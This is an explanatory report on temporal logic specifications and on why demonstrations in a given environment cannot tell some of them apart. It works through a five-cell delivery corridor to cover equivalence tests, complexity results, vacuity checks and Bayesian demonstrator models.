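# Temporal specifications that demonstrations cannot tell apart in a given environment

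## What are temporal specifications, environments and demonstrations?

A temporal specification is an exact rule that accepts some sequences of events and rejects the rest. It can express tasks that can't be judged from a single moment, such as fetching a parcel before going to a desk, or reaching the desk without ever crossing a wet floor. Engineers use these rules to verify software, monitor running systems and instruct robots. The rules are hard to write, so an alternative is to learn them from demonstrations, which are records of someone doing the task well.

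Two temporal specifications may disagree only about sequences that are impossible in the environment, or that a competent demonstrator has no reason to produce. Demonstrations from that environment will then fit both equally well, however many there are. How much this matters depends on where someone applies the learned specification next.

### Labels, traces and formulas

The building blocks are atomic propositions, statements that are true or false at any moment and cannot be broken down into simpler ones. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, give the example "The robot is in the lab". A labelling function assigns to each state of the world the set of propositions that hold there, called the state's event label. If the set is empty, the label is "nothing". According to *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal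 Logic at Runtime* (2026), the label on a working robot is a row of true/false indicators, such as light_on, supplied by simulators and perception systems. Sensors make mistakes, but the ambiguities this report covers arise even when every label is correct.

A trace is the sequence of labels that an episode produces. In an example from Tumova and colleagues, a robot leaves its charger and produces {lab, charger, wifi}, {lab, wifi}, {kitchen, wifi}, and so on. They record a new label only when something changes. Other conventions record one label per time step or per map cell, and the choice of convention affects any rule that mentions the "next" label.

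Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for verifying computer programs, provides a language for rules about traces. Its formulas combine propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and a few temporal operators. Counting positions in the trace from 0:

- p holds at position i if p belongs to the label at i.
- X φ ("next") holds at i if φ holds at i + 1.
- φ U ψ ("until") holds at i if ψ holds at some position j ≥ i and φ holds at every position from i up to, but not including, j.
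- F φ ("eventually") is short for true U φ, so it holds at i if φ holds at i or later.
- G φ ("always") is short for ¬F ¬φ, so it holds at i if φ holds at i and at every later position.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at position 0. "Eventually" includes the present moment, and "until" requires ψ to hold at some point. Operators can be nested to express useful patterns. For example, G(a → F b) requires a response b to every request a, and GF a requires a to hold infinitely often.

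Changing the order of symbols can change the rule, and even experts make this mistake. Tumova and colleagues want their robot to avoid an epoxy floor, but the formula they print is ¬G epoxy, which only requires the robot to be off the epoxy at some moment. The rule they describe in words is G ¬epoxy, which requires the robot to stay off the epoxy at every moment. A robot that never touches the epoxy satisfies both formulas, so recordings of its good behaviour would not reveal the mistake.

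### Finite and infinite traces

Pnueli's logic applies to traces that go on forever, which suits a system that runs indefinitely, such as an operating system, better than a task that ends, such as a delivery. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) examines the version for traces that end, known as LTLf. The syntax is the same, but F and G range only over positions up to the last one, and X φ is false at the last position because there is no next one.

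GF φ (φ keeps recurring) and FG φ (φ eventually holds for good) are different requirements on infinite traces, but on finite traces both require only that φ hold at the last position, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out. Some formulas that are satisfiable on infinite traces are unsatisfiable on finite ones. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali, in *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*, consider the conjunction of F a, G(a → F b), G(b → F a) and G(¬a ∨ ¬b). An endless alternation of a and b satisfies it, but no finite trace does, because the last a or b would have to be followed by the other.

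For many formulas the difference doesn't matter, and De Giacomo and colleagues give an exact test for identifying them. The test extends each finite trace forever with steps labeled "end", at which every other proposition is false. A formula passes if its ordinary LTL verdict on the extended trace always matches its LTLf verdict on the original. F d and G ¬w pass because the padding adds no new d or w. G d fails because d is false in the padding.

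A finite part of a trace is sometimes enough to decide whether the whole trace satisfies a formula. *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (2018) uses the standard terms for this. A finite beginning is a good prefix if every infinite continuation of it satisfies the formula, and a bad prefix if none does. Once d has occurred, F d is satisfied whatever follows. A single w refutes G ¬w, but no finite stretch of dry floor can confirm it.

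### Environments, policies and reward machines

The usual model of an environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). In *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020), an MDP has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a probability p(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function, and a discount factor that can make later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) adds an initial state, a set of propositions and a labelling function to form a labelled MDP. If every action has exactly one outcome, a labelled transition system (states, labels and arrows between states) is enough.

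A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy from the initial state yields a trajectory of states and actions, and reading off the labels yields a trace. A trace is feasible if some choice of actions produces it with positive probability. Feasibility therefore depends on the environment and not on anyone's goals. Most conceivable traces are infeasible in most environments because of constraints such as walls, doors and the order of rooms.

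An ordinary reward function assigns a number to a single transition, so it cannot express "coffee first, then the office". Toro Icarte and colleagues express such tasks with a reward machine, which is a finite automaton that reads one label at a time, moves between its own internal states and outputs rewards. Their example is an office laid out as a grid, with a coffee spot and some fragile decorations. The machine stays in its first state until the robot reaches coffee or breaks a decoration. Reaching coffee moves the machine to its second state, where reaching the office ends the episode with a reward of 1. Breaking a decoration in either state ends the episode with no reward. The reward for the same step into the office therefore depends on the history, but the pair (environment state, machine state) contains all the information about the history needed to determine it.

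Reward machines and temporal formulas can state many of the same tasks. Machines are somewhat more expressive because they can recognise any regular pattern of labels, including "the trace has even length", which De Giacomo and Vardi list as a property that LTLf cannot express. Machines also share the problem that this introduction began with. Xu and colleagues observe in a footnote that several reward machines can encode the reward of one MDP, agreeing on every label sequence the MDP permits but differing on others. They assume a unique machine for ease of exposition and note that their algorithm works without the assumption. This is reasonable when the aim is a good policy for that same MDP, but less so when the aim is to learn which task the machine describes.

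### Learning from successes alone

In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017) give the learner a model of the environment without its rewards, a collection of demonstrations by a teacher attempting an unknown task, and a class of candidate specifications. The learner returns the candidate that is most probable given the model and the demonstrations. Their demonstrations record states and actions, but for formulas over labels, only the resulting trace matters. In their example, the agent must reach a recharging tile without touching lava, and if it has stepped in water, it must visit a drying tile before it recharges. The learner doesn't know these rules and sees only paths across a coloured grid.

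More commonly, the learner gets both positive and negative examples. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, start from a set of positive traces and a set of negative ones, and look for the smallest formula that keeps misclassification within a chosen threshold. (Their contribution is to let each recorded trace differ from the true one by a bounded number of propositions, to allow for faulty sensors.) Without the negative traces, the smallest formula that fits is one that accepts every trace.

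A successful demonstration rules out a candidate specification only if the candidate rejects that trace, so it can never rule out a candidate for being too permissive. *Learning Temporal Logic Properties* (2022) concludes that a learner given only positive examples must also prefer specific formulas, or it will end up with tautologies. But if the learner always prefers the most specific formula, it will choose one that accepts the recorded traces and no others, which is also useless.

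Between these extremes, many candidate specifications usually fit the demonstrations. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021) opens with a single demonstration on a similar grid and two candidate automata for it. One requires the agent to avoid lava and reach the recharging tile, and the other adds the drying rule. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) describes learning such history-dependent constraints as ill-posed. Choosing among candidates that fit requires another criterion, such as a preference for short formulas, a prior over tasks, or a model of how demonstrators pick their actions.

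### The corridor example

An environment with five cells is enough to separate two sources of this trouble. A delivery robot starts in cell S. The other cells are a shelf P, where it picks up a parcel (label p), a hall H, a patch of wet floor W (label w) and a desk D (label d). S and H carry no label. The possible moves are

S → P, P → H, H → D, H → W, W → D,

and D is absorbing, which means that a robot at the desk stays there and the label d repeats forever. The robot has a choice only in the hall, and it passes through the hall once, so a whole policy comes down to one number, the probability of stepping onto the wet floor. With one label per time step, starting with the label of S, the corridor allows exactly two infinite traces:

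- direct: nothing, p, nothing, d, d, d, …
- across the wet floor: nothing, p, nothing, w, d, d, d, …

Now take three formulas that a person might have in mind when asking for a delivery.

| Formula | Requirement | Direct trace | Trace across the wet floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = F d | reach the desk | accepts | accepts |
| B = F(p ∧ F d) | collect the parcel, then reach the desk | accepts | accepts |
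| C = F d ∧ G ¬w | reach the desk and never touch the wet floor | accepts | rejects |

Recordings of real episodes are finite, but this makes no difference here as long as they run until the robot reaches the desk. In general, C has no good prefix, because a robot could still move onto wet floor after delivering. In the corridor, however, the robot can go no further than the desk, so all three verdicts are final when it arrives.

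A and B are different tasks. A robot that went straight to the desk empty-handed would produce the trace "nothing, d, d, d, …", which is a distinguishing trace for the pair because it satisfies A and violates B. No policy can produce this trace in the corridor, because the only way out of S leads to the shelf. Taxi, a standard benchmark in which a cab must pick up a passenger (p) and drop them at a goal (g), has a similar pair of formulas. Roy and Huang (2026) note in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* that F g and F(p ∧ F g) agree on every feasible trace there, since delivery requires a prior pickup.

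A feasible trace distinguishes A from C. The robot can cross the wet floor, which A accepts and C rejects. But a demonstrator in a hurry never produces that trace, because the direct route takes three moves and the wet one takes four. If the task is A, the demonstrator goes direct to save a move; if it is C, the demonstrator goes direct because C requires it. The recordings are identical. One successful crossing would eliminate C, but no successful demonstration of C could eliminate A, since every trace that satisfies C also satisfies A.

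Dynamics ambiguity is uncertainty between formulas that differ only on infeasible traces, as A and B do in the corridor. Demonstrator ambiguity is uncertainty between formulas that differ on feasible traces that the demonstrators never produce, as A and C do when everyone is in a hurry. Asking a bystander whether the wet route is acceptable could distinguish A from C, but no judgment about a feasible trace in this corridor could distinguish A from B.

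## When do two specifications mean the same thing in one environment?

Roy and Huang give an exact definition of the relation that holds between A and B in the corridor. They need one because their learner asks a teacher to judge traces and should not spend questions on traces that cannot occur. Write L(φ) for the language of a formula φ, which is the set of traces it accepts, and L(E) for the set of feasible traces of an environment E. The symmetric difference L(φ) △ L(ψ) is the set of traces that exactly one of the two formulas accepts, so its members are the distinguishing traces for φ and ψ. The formulas are equivalent relative to E if

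L(E) ∩ (L(φ) △ L(ψ)) = ∅,

that is, if no feasible trace is a distinguishing trace.

Two formulas are equivalent in an environment E when they agree on a fixed set of traces, L(E), so equivalence sorts all formulas into classes. An environment with no constraints is one extreme. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) calls a transition system "complete" if it generates every possible trace, and notes that a formula is valid (true of all traces) exactly when the complete system satisfies it. In that environment, two formulas are equivalent only if they have the same language. Adding a wall or locked door removes traces from L(E), which can merge classes but never split one.

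### The strongest and weakest members of a class

On feasible traces, every member of φ's class must give the same verdicts as φ. On infeasible traces, any verdict will do. A formula therefore belongs to the class exactly when its language has the form

(L(φ) ∩ L(E)) ∪ J,

where J contains only infeasible traces. An empty J gives the smallest language in the class, and a J that contains every infeasible trace gives the largest. In the usual terminology, which *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) follows, a formula is weaker than another if it admits a larger set of traces.

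Suppose a formula ε describes the environment, so L(ε) = L(E). The strongest member of φ's class is then φ ∧ ε, and the weakest is ε → φ. A formula ψ is equivalent to φ exactly when it lies between these two, meaning that φ ∧ ε implies ψ and ψ implies ε → φ. On a feasible trace, ε is true, so the two implications reduce to φ → ψ and ψ → φ. On an infeasible trace, ε is false, which makes φ ∧ ε false and ε → φ true, so both implications hold whether or not ψ is true.

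The corridor has such an ε. Let n stand for the empty label, and for this one formula let p, w and d each mean that the label contains that proposition and no other. Then

ε = n ∧ X p ∧ XX n ∧ XXX(G d ∨ (w ∧ X G d)).

The weakest member of C's class, ε → C, rejects only one infinite trace, the one across the wet floor. It accepts traces in which the robot crosses two wet patches or stands in the water forever, because neither is possible in the corridor. In another building, the formula would rule out almost none of the ways a robot could cross a wet floor.

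Some environments have no describing formula. For example, if a robot shuttles between two unlabelled cells and can end its episode only in the second, every complete trace has an even number of labels, a property LTLf cannot express. This environment also has no strongest formula equivalent to "true". Any such formula must accept every feasible trace, and because it cannot accept only those, it also accepts some infeasible trace. Adding a clause that excludes that one trace gives a stronger formula in the same class, and this step can be repeated without end. The class still has a smallest and a largest language, but expressing them requires an automaton.

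Equivalent formulas are interchangeable under "not", "and" and "or", but not under temporal operators. A and B are equivalent in the corridor, but G A and G B are not. The direct trace satisfies G A, because at every moment the robot is at the desk or will reach it later. It violates G B, because from the hall onwards no parcel pickup is present or still to come. This difference arises because G also evaluates its argument on the later parts of a trace, and the part that begins in the hall is not a trace that the corridor can produce from its start. Replacing one part of a long formula with a simpler part that is equivalent in the environment may therefore change the verdict of the whole formula.

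### Four classes in the corridor

The corridor has only two complete traces, so a formula's meaning there depends only on which of them satisfy it. There are four possible combinations, and each occurs for some formula.

| Feasible traces accepted | Some members | Strongest member | Weakest member |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | true, A, B | ε | true |
| direct only | C, G ¬w | ε ∧ G ¬w | ε → G ¬w |
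| wet only | F w | ε ∧ F w | ε → F w |
| neither | false, G ¬p | false | ¬ε |

A is in the same class as "true", which every trace satisfies. The robot cannot avoid reaching the desk, so requiring it to do so rules out no traces. For the same reason, C is equivalent to G ¬w, which only forbids the wet floor. The last class contains every formula that cannot be satisfied in the corridor, such as one that forbids ever touching a parcel. Roy and Huang mention a similar case in Office world, a grid of rooms used in work on reward machines. The agent always starts in an unlabelled cell, so any formula that requires it to start in a labelled one is equivalent to "false".

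In general, k feasible infinite traces give exactly 2ᵏ classes. Any two different traces differ on some proposition at some position, and a formula with enough X operators can test that position. Combining such tests with "and", "or" and "not" can pick out any subset of the k traces. Ten feasible traces therefore give 1,024 classes. In the corridor, formulas fall into very few classes because the robot has so few choices.

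The count of four also depends on when an episode may end. It holds for infinite traces, and for finite ones that stop on arrival at the desk. Roy and Huang treat every nonempty run from the start state as a feasible trace, including a run that breaks off halfway. The one-label trace "nothing" is then feasible but does not satisfy A, so A is no longer equivalent to "true". A and B remain equivalent, because no unfinished delivery satisfies either. But the number of classes becomes infinite, because the robot can wait at the desk for any number of steps, and for each k there is a formula that requires at least k labels. A claim that two formulas are equivalent in an environment is therefore incomplete unless it states when episodes can end.

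### Searching for a distinguishing trace

An environment with loops has infinitely many feasible traces, so listing them all is impossible. The standard alternative relies on the idea, from Vardi and Wolper's *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Automatic Program Verification* (1986), that for any temporal formula one can build an automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying it. For finite traces, the test works as follows.

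1. Translate φ and ψ into deterministic finite automata. Each reads a trace one label at a time and is in an accepting state exactly when the trace so far satisfies its formula.
2. Run the environment and the two automata side by side. A state of this product consists of an environment state and one state from each automaton. Whenever the environment moves, both automata read the new label.
3. Search the product from the start, shortest paths first. If the search reaches a point where an episode may end and exactly one automaton accepts, the labels along the path form a shortest feasible distinguishing trace.
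4. If the search runs out of new product states, the formulas are equivalent relative to the environment.

The product is finite, so the search always ends. Roy and Huang's implementation mostly uses formula progression instead of building the automata. After each label, progression rewrites a formula into what the rest of the trace must satisfy. F d becomes "true" once d has occurred and otherwise stays F d. G ¬w becomes "false" after a w and otherwise stays G ¬w. If the trace stops, an outstanding F counts as violated and an outstanding G as satisfied. The search then runs over triples of an environment state and two remaining formulas. It can abandon any branch where the two formulas are identical, since no continuation could satisfy one and violate the other.

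When the search compares A with B, the label of S leaves F d for A and F(p ∧ F d) for B. The only move leads to the shelf, whose label p reduces B's remaining formula to F d. The two remaining formulas are now the same, so no trace in this environment distinguishes A from B. Roy and Huang's rewriting rules would leave B's remaining formula as "F d or B" instead of simplifying it to F d. The search would then continue to the desk, where both formulas become "true", and reach the same conclusion. Without the environment, the search would also have tried d as the first label, which already separates the two.

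For A against C the search has to go further.

| Trace so far | Remains of A | Remains of C | Verdicts if it stopped here |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | F d | F d ∧ G ¬w | both reject |
| nothing, p | F d | F d ∧ G ¬w | both reject |
| nothing, p, nothing | F d | F d ∧ G ¬w | both reject |
| nothing, p, nothing, d | true | G ¬w | both accept |
| nothing, p, nothing, w | F d | false | both reject |
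| nothing, p, nothing, w, d | true | false | A accepts, C rejects |

Waiting at the desk after the direct route leads back to a triple the search has already visited, so that branch closes. The other branch produces the distinguishing trace after five labels. The formulas had already diverged one label earlier, when C became unsatisfiable, but A had not yet accepted anything.

Infinite traces have no final label at which to compare verdicts. Each automaton instead accepts or rejects a trace according to which of its states recur forever, so we search for a path to a loop that satisfies one formula and violates the other. In this example, the loop is the robot staying at the desk after a wet crossing.

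Sampling is a poor substitute for the full search. If a randomly sampled trace separates two formulas, they are not equivalent, but Roy and Huang point out that failing to find such a trace does not prove they are equivalent.

### What the test costs

Model checking is the problem of deciding whether every trace of a system satisfies a formula. Testing equivalence is a case of model checking, because φ and ψ are equivalent relative to E exactly when E satisfies "φ if and only if ψ". Model checking also reduces to testing equivalence, because E satisfies φ exactly when φ is equivalent to "true" relative to E. Results about the difficulty of model checking therefore apply to testing equivalence.

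*The Tractability of Model-Checking for LTL* (Bauland, Mundhenk and colleagues, 2008) credits a 1985 paper by Sistla and Clarke with the result that model checking for ordinary LTL is either NP-complete or PSPACE-complete, depending on which temporal operators the formulas use. (A PSPACE problem can be solved with memory that grows only polynomially with the input, though the known algorithms may take exponential time. "Complete" means that no problem in the class is harder.) Searching for a trace that separates two formulas built from F and G alone, like A, B and C, is NP-complete. Allowing "until", or X alongside F, makes it PSPACE-complete.

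For finite traces, Bansal, Li and colleagues (2023) prove in *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* that model checking is PSPACE-complete when the system's executions end. The automaton for the negated formula can have exponentially many states, but the algorithm generates them as needed and keeps only enough to take the next step. Progression has a worse worst-case bound, because the number of pairs of remaining formulas can be doubly exponential in the length of the originals. However, it constructs only the pairs that the environment can reach, and it stops at the first distinguishing trace.

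For systems that never stop, Bansal and colleagues count an infinite execution as satisfying an LTLf formula if some finite beginning of it does. Model checking then becomes EXPSPACE-complete, exponentially harder than for systems that terminate. This convention suits a robot that must achieve a goal at some point, but it would make the equivalence test unreliable. In the corridor, A and C both reject the one-label trace "nothing", so every execution has a beginning that satisfies "A if and only if C", and the test would wrongly pass. Equivalence requires the two specifications to agree at every point where an episode may end, which the terminating version of the problem checks.

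Checking whether two specifications mean the same thing in an environment is easier when episode length is limited. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) reports that LTLf satisfiability, the question of whether any trace satisfies a given formula, drops from PSPACE-complete to NP-complete when traces have bounded length. The search for a trace that distinguishes two specifications becomes easier in the same way, because checking a short trace against both formulas is quick.

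The other case is a task already written as a reward machine. Xu and colleagues treat two machines as equivalent relative to an environment if they never output different rewards on a feasible step. The machines are already deterministic automata, so checking this doesn't require translating formulas, which is the source of the exponential growth. The product of the two machines and the environment has at most as many states as their three sizes multiplied together.

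### When outcomes are random

The corridor has been deterministic so far, but random transitions make little difference for finite traces. If every transition in a finite path is possible, a policy that picks the right actions gives the path positive probability, because a product of finitely many positive numbers is positive. The same search therefore works on a graph with an arrow for every transition whose probability is above zero.

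An infinite trace can be possible in an environment and still have probability zero. Suppose the wet floor is slippery, and a robot on it reaches the desk with probability 1/2 at each step and otherwise stays where it is. Every finite beginning of the trace "nothing, p, nothing, w, w, w, …" can occur, whereas an impossible trace has a beginning that no sequence of moves can produce. But the robot has only a 1/2ᵏ chance of still being on the wet floor after k attempts to leave, so the probability that it stays there forever is zero.

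A and "true" disagree on that trace. Whether they are equivalent in the slippery corridor depends on whether such a trace counts. Throwing out every infinite trace of probability zero would be too crude: if a robot's label depends on a fair coin at every step, each individual infinite trace has probability zero, and nothing would be left. The sensible condition is about sets of traces. Two formulas are equivalent in an MDP if

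P^π(L(φ) △ L(ψ)) = 0 for every policy π,

where P^π is the probability of a set of traces under π, and π may base its choices on the whole history. By this standard A is equivalent to "true" in the slippery corridor, because the robot reaches the desk with probability one whatever it does. C remains separate from both, since a policy can choose to step onto the wet floor.

Under this condition, two formulas are equivalent only if every policy has zero probability of producing an episode on which they differ. If some policy produces such an episode once in a billion, the formulas are not equivalent, although nobody would find this out by watching.

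In a finite MDP, the answer does not depend on the size of the probabilities. If the 1/2 were 0.001, the robot would spend longer on the wet floor but would still leave with probability one. In *Termination of Probabilistic Concurrent Programs*, Hart, Sharir and Pnueli studied processes that share a finite state space and are meant to reach a set of goal states. Their conditions for reaching a goal state with probability one depend only on the topology of the transitions. *Average Case Analysis of the Classical Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) notes that algorithms for deciding whether a policy can achieve an objective with probability one use only the MDP's graph and a record of which vertices belong to the decision maker and which to chance.

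That record affects which specifications are equivalent. Suppose the wet floor also has a "wait" action. The graph already has an arrow from W back to itself, but now the robot can choose to follow it every time. Under the policy that always waits, the trace that stays on the wet floor forever has probability one, so A is no longer equivalent to "true".

The general test builds the product of the MDP with a deterministic automaton that accepts when φ and ψ disagree, then looks for end components. An end component is a set of product states, with some actions allowed in each, that no random outcome of those actions can leave and within which every state can reach every other. A policy that stays in an end component and keeps trying all the allowed actions visits every state in it infinitely often with probability one, and the states visited infinitely often determine whether the automaton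 accepts. Some policy therefore gives the disagreement positive probability exactly when an accepting end component is reachable. In the slippery corridor, the wet cell is not an end component because a random outcome can move the robot out, but it becomes one if the robot has a "wait" action. The test depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their exact probabilities.

In an infinite MDP, whether two specifications are equivalent can depend on the transition probabilities, not just on which transitions are possible. Suppose the floor gets stickier, so that the robot's chance of leaving is 1/4 at the first attempt, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on. The probability of never leaving is (1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)…, which is 1/2. The possible transitions are the same as with a constant chance of leaving, but A and "true" are no longer equivalent. Tracking how sticky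 the floor has become takes infinitely many states, so this cannot happen in a finite MDP.

Chance also raises the worst-case complexity. A concurrent probabilistic program combines choices with chance, as an MDP does. In *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification*, Courcoubetis and Yannakakis show that testing such a program against an LTL formula takes time polynomial in the program and doubly exponential in the formula. They also prove that the problem is complete for doubly exponential time, so no algorithm can avoid this in general. For a sequential program, which has chance but no choices, the problem is in PSPACE. Fixing a policy removes the choices from an MDP, so it is easier to check whether two formulas agree under one known policy than under all of them.

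### Formulas that hold for the wrong reason

Engineers who verify hardware and software met a version of this problem long before anyone tried to learn formulas from demonstrations. When a check fails, a model checker can show the user a trace that violates the formula, but traditionally it reports only success when the check passes. Kupferman and Vardi's *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* gives the example "every request is eventually followed by a grant". A system in which nobody ever sends a request satisfies this formula vacuously, so the check passes even though the model or the formula may contain a mistake, such as a misspelt signal name.

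Suppose the corridor robot also has labels for an alarm (a) and for halting (h), and the corridor contains no alarm. G(a → F h) requires the robot to halt at some point after an alarm, and G(a → G ¬h) forbids it from halting once an alarm has sounded. Because no alarm sounds in the corridor, both formulas are equivalent there to "true". We therefore cannot tell from recordings made there which of these opposite rules the robot should follow.

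A common test for vacuity replaces part of a formula by "true" or "false", whichever makes the whole harder to satisfy, and runs the check again. Replacing F h by "false" turns the halting rule into G ¬a, "the alarm never sounds". If the system satisfies that as well, the part about halting did not affect the result. Kupferman and Vardi build on a method by Beer and colleagues, which also generates an "interesting witness" when satisfaction is not vacuous. For the halting rule, this would be a trace in which the alarm sounds and the robot then halts. Such a trace satisfies the original formula and violates the stricter one, so it is a distinguishing trace for the two. Vacuity detection is therefore an equivalence test between a formula and an altered copy of itself. Researchers have since proposed several definitions of vacuity, discussed in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010),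 that sometimes differ on which formulas count as vacuous.

This check would miss the corridor's ambiguity. B, "collect the parcel, then reach the desk", holds on every trace. Replacing either p or F d with "false" makes the formula unsatisfiable, so the modified formula fails and B counts as satisfied for a good reason, since the robot does collect the parcel and then reach the desk. But B is still equivalent in the corridor to A, which leaves out the parcel, and to "true". To discover that, someone has to think of A as a rival and compare the two formulas directly.

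## What stays hidden because demonstrators never go there?

The corridor allows a trace that satisfies only one of A and C, but demonstrators in a hurry never produce it. How much a learner can infer about the wet floor from their recordings depends on why they choose their routes, which the learner usually has to guess.

### Possible, sensible and recorded traces

There are three sets of traces to distinguish. The largest, L(E), contains every trace the environment allows. The second is the subset that a competent demonstrator of the task would produce, and the third is the subset of those that someone actually recorded. (A demonstrator's slip or a faulty sensor can put a recording outside the second set, or even outside L(E).) When everyone in the corridor is in a hurry, L(E) contains two traces, while the other two sets contain only the direct trace.

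Competent demonstrators don't take slow routes, and they avoid hazards whether or not the task forbids them. They also rarely make mistakes, so they rarely show how to recover from one, and rules that apply only after a mistake are especially hard to learn. Suppose a robot carries a cup across a room and three episodes are possible: it spills nothing, it spills and wipes the floor, or it spills and leaves the puddle. If no demonstrator spills, the recordings satisfy G(spill → F wipe), "wipe up after any spill". They also satisfy G(spill → G ¬wipe), which forbids wiping after a spill, and G ¬spill, which forbids spilling at all. Demonstrations could not tell apart the two alarm rules in the last section for a similar reason, but no alarm could sound in that corridor, whereas this robot may well spill something later.

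The recorded set can be smaller than the middle one because nobody happened to record some sensible trace. Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata*, learn an automaton whose states track which sub-goals the demonstrator has completed. The automaton has a transition only if some demonstration made that step. In one example, the task is to build a tower with a red and a yellow block at the base and a green one on top. If every recorded operator happened to start with red, the automaton would have no way to start with yellow, though the tower would stand just as well. Recordings of failures could fill some of these gaps, but Baert and colleagues note that collecting them can be dangerous.

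Bad recordings can also hide evidence that a demonstrator did provide. Suppose the corridor robot crosses the wet floor and the sensor misses the w, so the recording reads "nothing, p, nothing, nothing, d". The tolerance that Fahim and colleagues build in for faulty sensors doesn't help here, because the recording already fits C, so the crossing no longer counts against C. A learner with a map of the corridor could infer the wet crossing, because no route produces this recording and the wet crossing is the only feasible trace that ends on arrival and differs from it by one proposition.

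### What ten direct runs are worth

Suppose we correctly record ten successful deliveries, all by the direct route. A demonstrator who always satisfies C has only one trace to choose from, so these recordings have probability 1 under C. Their probability under A depends on how the demonstrator chooses between the two routes.

Suppose the probability of each satisfying trace is proportional to exp(−β × number of moves), where β measures how much demonstrators care about saving moves. The direct route takes three moves and the wet one four, so

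P(direct | A) = e^(−3β) / (e^(−3β) + e^(−4β)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β)).

| Demonstrator | P(direct given A), one run | P(data given A), ten runs | Odds for C over A from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks evenly (β = 0) | 0.5 | 1/1024 | 1,024 to 1 |
| Usually saves moves (β = 3) | 0.953 | 0.615 | 1.6 to 1 |
| Always takes the shortest route (β → ∞) | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |

The same ten recordings are overwhelming evidence for C in the first row, very weak evidence in the second and no evidence in the third. To reach odds of at least 20 to 1, a learner needs five direct runs if β = 0 and 62 if β = 3. If demonstrators always take the shortest route, no number of direct runs can produce those odds.

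The recordings don't determine β either. A fits them best when β is infinite, and then it fits exactly as well as C does. A learner that estimates β and the formula together will therefore find no evidence for C in these runs. It needs separate evidence of how much these people hurry, for instance from watching them do a task whose specification it already has.

The learner's inference also depends on how often it assumes demonstrators make mistakes. If it assumes they never fail, a single wet crossing eliminates C. But suppose it believes that people attempting C fail one time in ten, which in the corridor means crossing the wet floor. With β = 3, a crossing has a probability of only 0.047 under A, so seeing one would favour C by about 2 to 1, and the learner would treat the crossing as a mistake.

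### Why A and B always score the same

Enough recordings will separate A from C as long as β is finite, but no number of recordings will separate A from B. This second result can be proved for a large family of demonstrator models at once.

Write v_φ for the function that gives φ's verdict, 1 or 0, on each feasible trace. Suppose the likelihood of the recordings X uses the formula only through these verdicts, which means that for some function f

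P(X | φ, E) = f(X, E, v_φ).

If φ and ψ are equivalent relative to E, they give the same verdict on every feasible trace, so v_φ = v_ψ and the two likelihoods are equal. Bayes' rule then gives

P(φ | X, E) / P(ψ | X, E) = P(φ) / P(ψ).

The recordings do not change the learner's odds. The proof holds for any number of recordings, however competent the demonstrators are and however much they hurry. It covers every row of the table above and the version with mistakes.

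So only the prior can separate A from B. Suppose the prior halves a formula's probability for every extra symbol. F d has two symbols and F(p ∧ F d) has five, so A starts out favoured by 8 to 1, and the odds are the same after a million deliveries. That preference may be sensible, but it comes from a choice of notation made before the first delivery.

### Demonstrators with no motive except the task

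The first row of the table is close to a published method. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use the maximum-entropy distribution over traces, which is the least committed distribution that matches the demonstrators' success rate. If demonstrators satisfy a candidate formula at rate s and uniformly random actions would satisfy it at rate r, the method multiplies each satisfying trace's probability under random actions by s/r and each violating trace's by (1 − s)/(1 − r).

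In the corridor, random actions satisfy A every time and C half the time. Ten direct runs satisfy both, and their probability is 1/1024 under A and 1 under C. The model has no term for a preference for fewer moves, so it attributes the demonstrators' avoidance of the wet floor entirely to the task.

If several candidates fit the same demonstrations, the one that random actions satisfy least often gets the highest score. When one candidate implies another, the stricter one scores higher. In the cup example, if random actions make the three episodes equally likely, then after ten runs without a spill, "never spill" beats "wipe up after any spill" by 1,024 to 1, while "wipe up after any spill" and "never wipe after a spill" tie. The learner becomes confident that spilling is forbidden but learns nothing about what to do after a spill.

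Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues did infer a recovery rule from demonstrations in their experiment. Their robot already had instructions to recharge and avoid lava, and an operator gave it five demonstrations to convey the drying rule. The program searched 930 candidate rules in about 95 seconds, computing the random success rate for only 172 of them, and returned the drying rule. It could do so because some demonstrations went through the water. If none had, "never touch water", another candidate, would have scored higher.

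This first model has trouble with chance. It treats demonstrators as if they could choose whole traces, including the outcomes of random events, so it suits only deterministic environments or people who fix all their actions in advance. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, replace it with a demonstrator who picks each action knowing only what has happened so far. Their calculation works backwards through the tree of possible episodes:

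1. An episode that satisfies the formula is worth θ, and any other is worth 0.
2. Where chance decides, the value is the average over the outcomes.
3. Where the demonstrator decides, the value V is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) over the available actions, where Q is the value of taking an action. The demonstrator takes an action with probability exp(Q − V).
4. The program adjusts θ until the predicted success rate matches the observed one.

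The full tree grows exponentially with episode length. A binary decision diagram compresses it by merging identical branches and skipping decisions that make no difference, and the diagram's size provably grows only linearly.

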